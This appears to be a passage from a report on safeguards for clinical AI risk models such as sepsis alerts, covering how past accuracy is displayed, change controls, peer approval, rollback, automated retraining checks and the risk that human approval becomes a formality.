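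A sepsis alert for an 84-year-old with kidney disease might include the line "9 of the last 50 alerts for patients like this were correct". The hospital would need enough past alerts for similar patients to make this figure reliable. With only 20 alerts, 5 of them correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to nearly 50%.

The experiment leaves some doubt even about the task it tested. Behzad and colleagues wrote in 2025 that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions compared with none, which is hard to reconcile with the later statement that information about overall accuracy didn't help. The two may rest on different comparisons.

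*Beyond Confidence Scores* also states that the AI's record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. Yet the researchers had chosen the cases so that, whenever the AI was confidently wrong, its accuracy for similar people was also above 80%, which would not normally suggest an error. Perhaps participants had learned from practice how far to trust that figure. Ward staff could learn this only slowly, because they seldom get immediate feedback.

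*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a related idea with clinicians, using a display that finds other chest X-rays with the same label as the AI's diagnosis so that the clinician can compare them with the patient's. Accuracy rose, particularly among radiologists who weren't confident in their decision. A nurse can't check a predicted risk of sepsis against images in this way, but might be able to compare the patient with earlier patients whose outcomes are known.

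The wording of a risk may also matter. In a skin cancer screening task, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that showing calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself, and that people adjusted their reliance better when they saw it as a frequency, such as "38 out of 100" instead of 38%. Confidence scores also have to be well calibrated. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* found that well-calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20%, but its 184 participants were solving logic puzzles.

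A line like this takes seconds to read, but keeping it current takes longer because someone has to check which earlier patients really had sepsis.

### Controls on what people can change

Doctors who doubt a prediction should be able to try other values on a scratch copy, without changing the patient's record. The screen should label the result as hypothetical, so that a colleague who glances at it doesn't mistake it for the patient's real risk.

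A hospital can protect the record by giving the prediction tool read-only access to source data. A doctor who finds that a recorded value is wrong then has to correct it in the main record system, where others can trace the change. Ko (2026) recommends limiting generative AI's ability to write to the record, and the same limit makes sense for a risk model.

Staff should also have to give a reason for each change. A determined cheat could still enter a false reason, just as the German doctors who made up dialysis sessions could easily have typed "dialysis". But an auditor would then have a specific claim to check against other records.

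Changes to the model itself need stronger controls because they affect every patient. Bhattacharya and colleagues, who had healthcare workers retrain a diabetes model by hand, recommend that a group of peers approve such changes. The peers could also share the mental effort. The researchers also recommend a version history and a way to restore earlier versions.

None of these sources measured what the controls cost in time, so the last column below gives only rough estimates.

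| Safeguard | Evidence | Likely cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch copy | A design principle, with no test of its effect on safety | Seconds per use |
| Source data that the tool cannot overwrite | Recommended by Ko for generative AI | A minute or two when a value needs correcting |
| Recorded reason | A design principle, not tested | Under a minute per change |
| Peer approval | Recommended by Bhattacharya and colleagues, not tested | Hours of work, and days of waiting |
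| Version history and rollback | Recommended by Bhattacharya and colleagues, not tested | Minutes to restore a version, but longer to set up |
| Retesting on untouched data | Tested on public data with artificial faults | Minutes of computing, and days to prepare the test patients |

To roll back a model, the hospital needs its own record of what it was running before. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends keeping this record separate from the vendor's, along with a log of changes. The saved version should include the alert threshold and the rules for preparing the data, since an old model with a new threshold will not behave as it used to.

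### Monitoring and withdrawal

The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend checking a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about patients. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to decide in advance which results would make them pause a model and what staff should do without it. For example, if a sepsis model goes offline at night, nurses need to know whether to return to an older alert or screen patients by hand.

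Besides accuracy, hospitals need to monitor how many alerts a tool produces and whether it is still useful. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting an alert budget, such as a maximum number of alerts per clinician per shift, and reviewing the tool if alerts increase without leading to more action. An accurate model can also stop being useful. UW Health retired one that predicted busy days in an emergency department, because the hospital had raised its normal staffing and no longer needed to call in extra doctors.

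Software can do some of the routine checking. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests each retrained model on a fixed set of patients, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. They tried it on a sepsis model, using public data and 4,067 test patients.

The original model caught 72.3% of sepsis cases. In one round, the researchers contaminated the training data with records from another hospital, and sensitivity fell to 70.2%. This was still above the system's fixed minimum, but the drop exceeded the 1.5-point limit, so the system sent the model for clinical review. In the last round, they corrupted the data badly, sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and the system rejected the model. The AUC had barely changed, from 0.922 to 0.912, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the drop in sensitivity.

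Because the researchers designed these faults to trigger particular decisions, the test mainly shows that the rules work as written. A more realistic test checked whether the system could tell when a batch of patients came from a different hospital. It did so reliably with batches of about 500 patients and gave no false alarms, but a small hospital might need weeks to see that many patients. The system also can't yet detect a change in what the data mean, such as when a new treatment makes a high lactate less dangerous.

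### One change request from start to finish

Suppose a doctor wants to remove patients over 80 from a sepsis model's training data because they are "outliers" who set off too many alerts. The hospital's steering dashboard has an age limit like the one in the diabetes experiments.

The doctor sets the limit on a scratch copy of the model, so the live model and the patients' charts don't change. This would catch a slip, such as typing 8 instead of 80, before it did any harm, but it wouldn't show whether the limit is a good idea.

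The doctor has to record a reason before sending the request. The reason "outliers" is easy to challenge, because an age of 180 is an error but an age of 84 is not. The complaint about alerts may be fair, but the hospital should respond by checking how many of the alerts for these patients are false, and perhaps by recalibrating the model.

The clinical owner would ask whether the hospital still plans to use the model for people over 80. If so, the model will make predictions about patients who were not in its training data. If not, the hospital needs another way to watch for sepsis in these patients. Joint Commission and CHAI call a similar case an "obvious example" of bias, where a tool developed on younger, healthier patients may do worse for older ones.

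The request then goes to a geriatrician and a data scientist. The geriatrician may know that sepsis can look different in very old people, which is a reason to keep those patients in the data. If each reviewer catches 70% of harmful requests and they judge independently, together they will catch 91%. They would catch fewer if both were tired of the same alerts, because their judgments would no longer be independent.

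Next, the hospital retrains the model and tests it on untouched data. The results below are invented.

| Patients with sepsis in the test set | Number | Caught by the old model | Caught by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or under | 75 | 45 (60%) | 50 (67%) |
| Over 80 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 9 (36%) |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 59 (59%) |

If the age limit had also removed older patients from the test set, the screen would show a rise from 60% to 67%. The untouched data instead show a fall of only one point, which is within the 1.5 points that Afdideh and colleagues allowed. The damage is obvious only in the separate row for patients over 80. Their system compares age groups by dividing patients into thirds, so people over 80 could be grouped with many younger patients, which would make the fall look smaller.

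Some of the drop from 15 to 9 could be luck, because there were only 25 older patients. The reviewers should ask for more test patients over 80 and should not approve the change in the meantime.

If nobody looked at the results by age, a silent evaluation might still reveal the problem. Staff could run the old and new versions side by side and see that the new one raised far fewer alerts for older patients. They would then have to check whether the missing alerts would have been false alarms or pointed to real cases.

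Monitoring after launch would take much longer to reveal the problem. If ten patients over 80 developed sepsis each month, the new model would catch three or four of them instead of six, and it could take months to be sure that the drop wasn't due to chance. The hospital could then roll back to the old model in minutes, but that would be too late to help the patients whose sepsis the new one had missed.

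### When approval becomes a formality

Most of these safeguards depend on someone reading carefully before approving. A common objection is that people who must approve everything soon stop reading. If a doctor must approve 60 predictions in a shift and spends 30 seconds on each, the task takes half an hour. If only one prediction is wrong, approving is the right decision for the other 59, which can teach the doctor to approve without reading. Joyce and colleagues accept that human review is not foolproof, because people can rely too much on the system they are supposed to check.

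They recommend matching the amount of review to the risk. A doctor who overrides one alert shouldn't need permission, while a change that affects every patient should always need approval. They also recommend that, if possible, the people who oversee a tool not be the ones who introduced it. Automatic tests can further reduce reviewers' work by stopping a bad model before it reaches them.

Hospitals can also monitor how clinicians respond to a model's recommendations. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends comparing override rates by ward, profession and seniority. If junior doctors on one ward accept every recommendation while senior doctors reject most of them, the hospital should find out why. The rates alone don't show whether the junior doctors trust the model too much, because accepting nearly every recommendation is sensible when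 nearly all of them are right.

A hospital can get better evidence of whether a clinician tends to follow the AI when it is wrong by having a second clinician judge the same cases without seeing the AI's advice, then comparing their answers. Doing this for every case would double the work, but the hospital could do it for one case in 50.

A hospital could occasionally send the people who review changes to a model a request it knows to be harmful, such as the one to remove patients over 80, to see whether they reject it. The hospital would have to block the change from going live whatever they decided. These replies are plausible, but they too are mostly recommendations, and they need staff time that small hospitals may not have.
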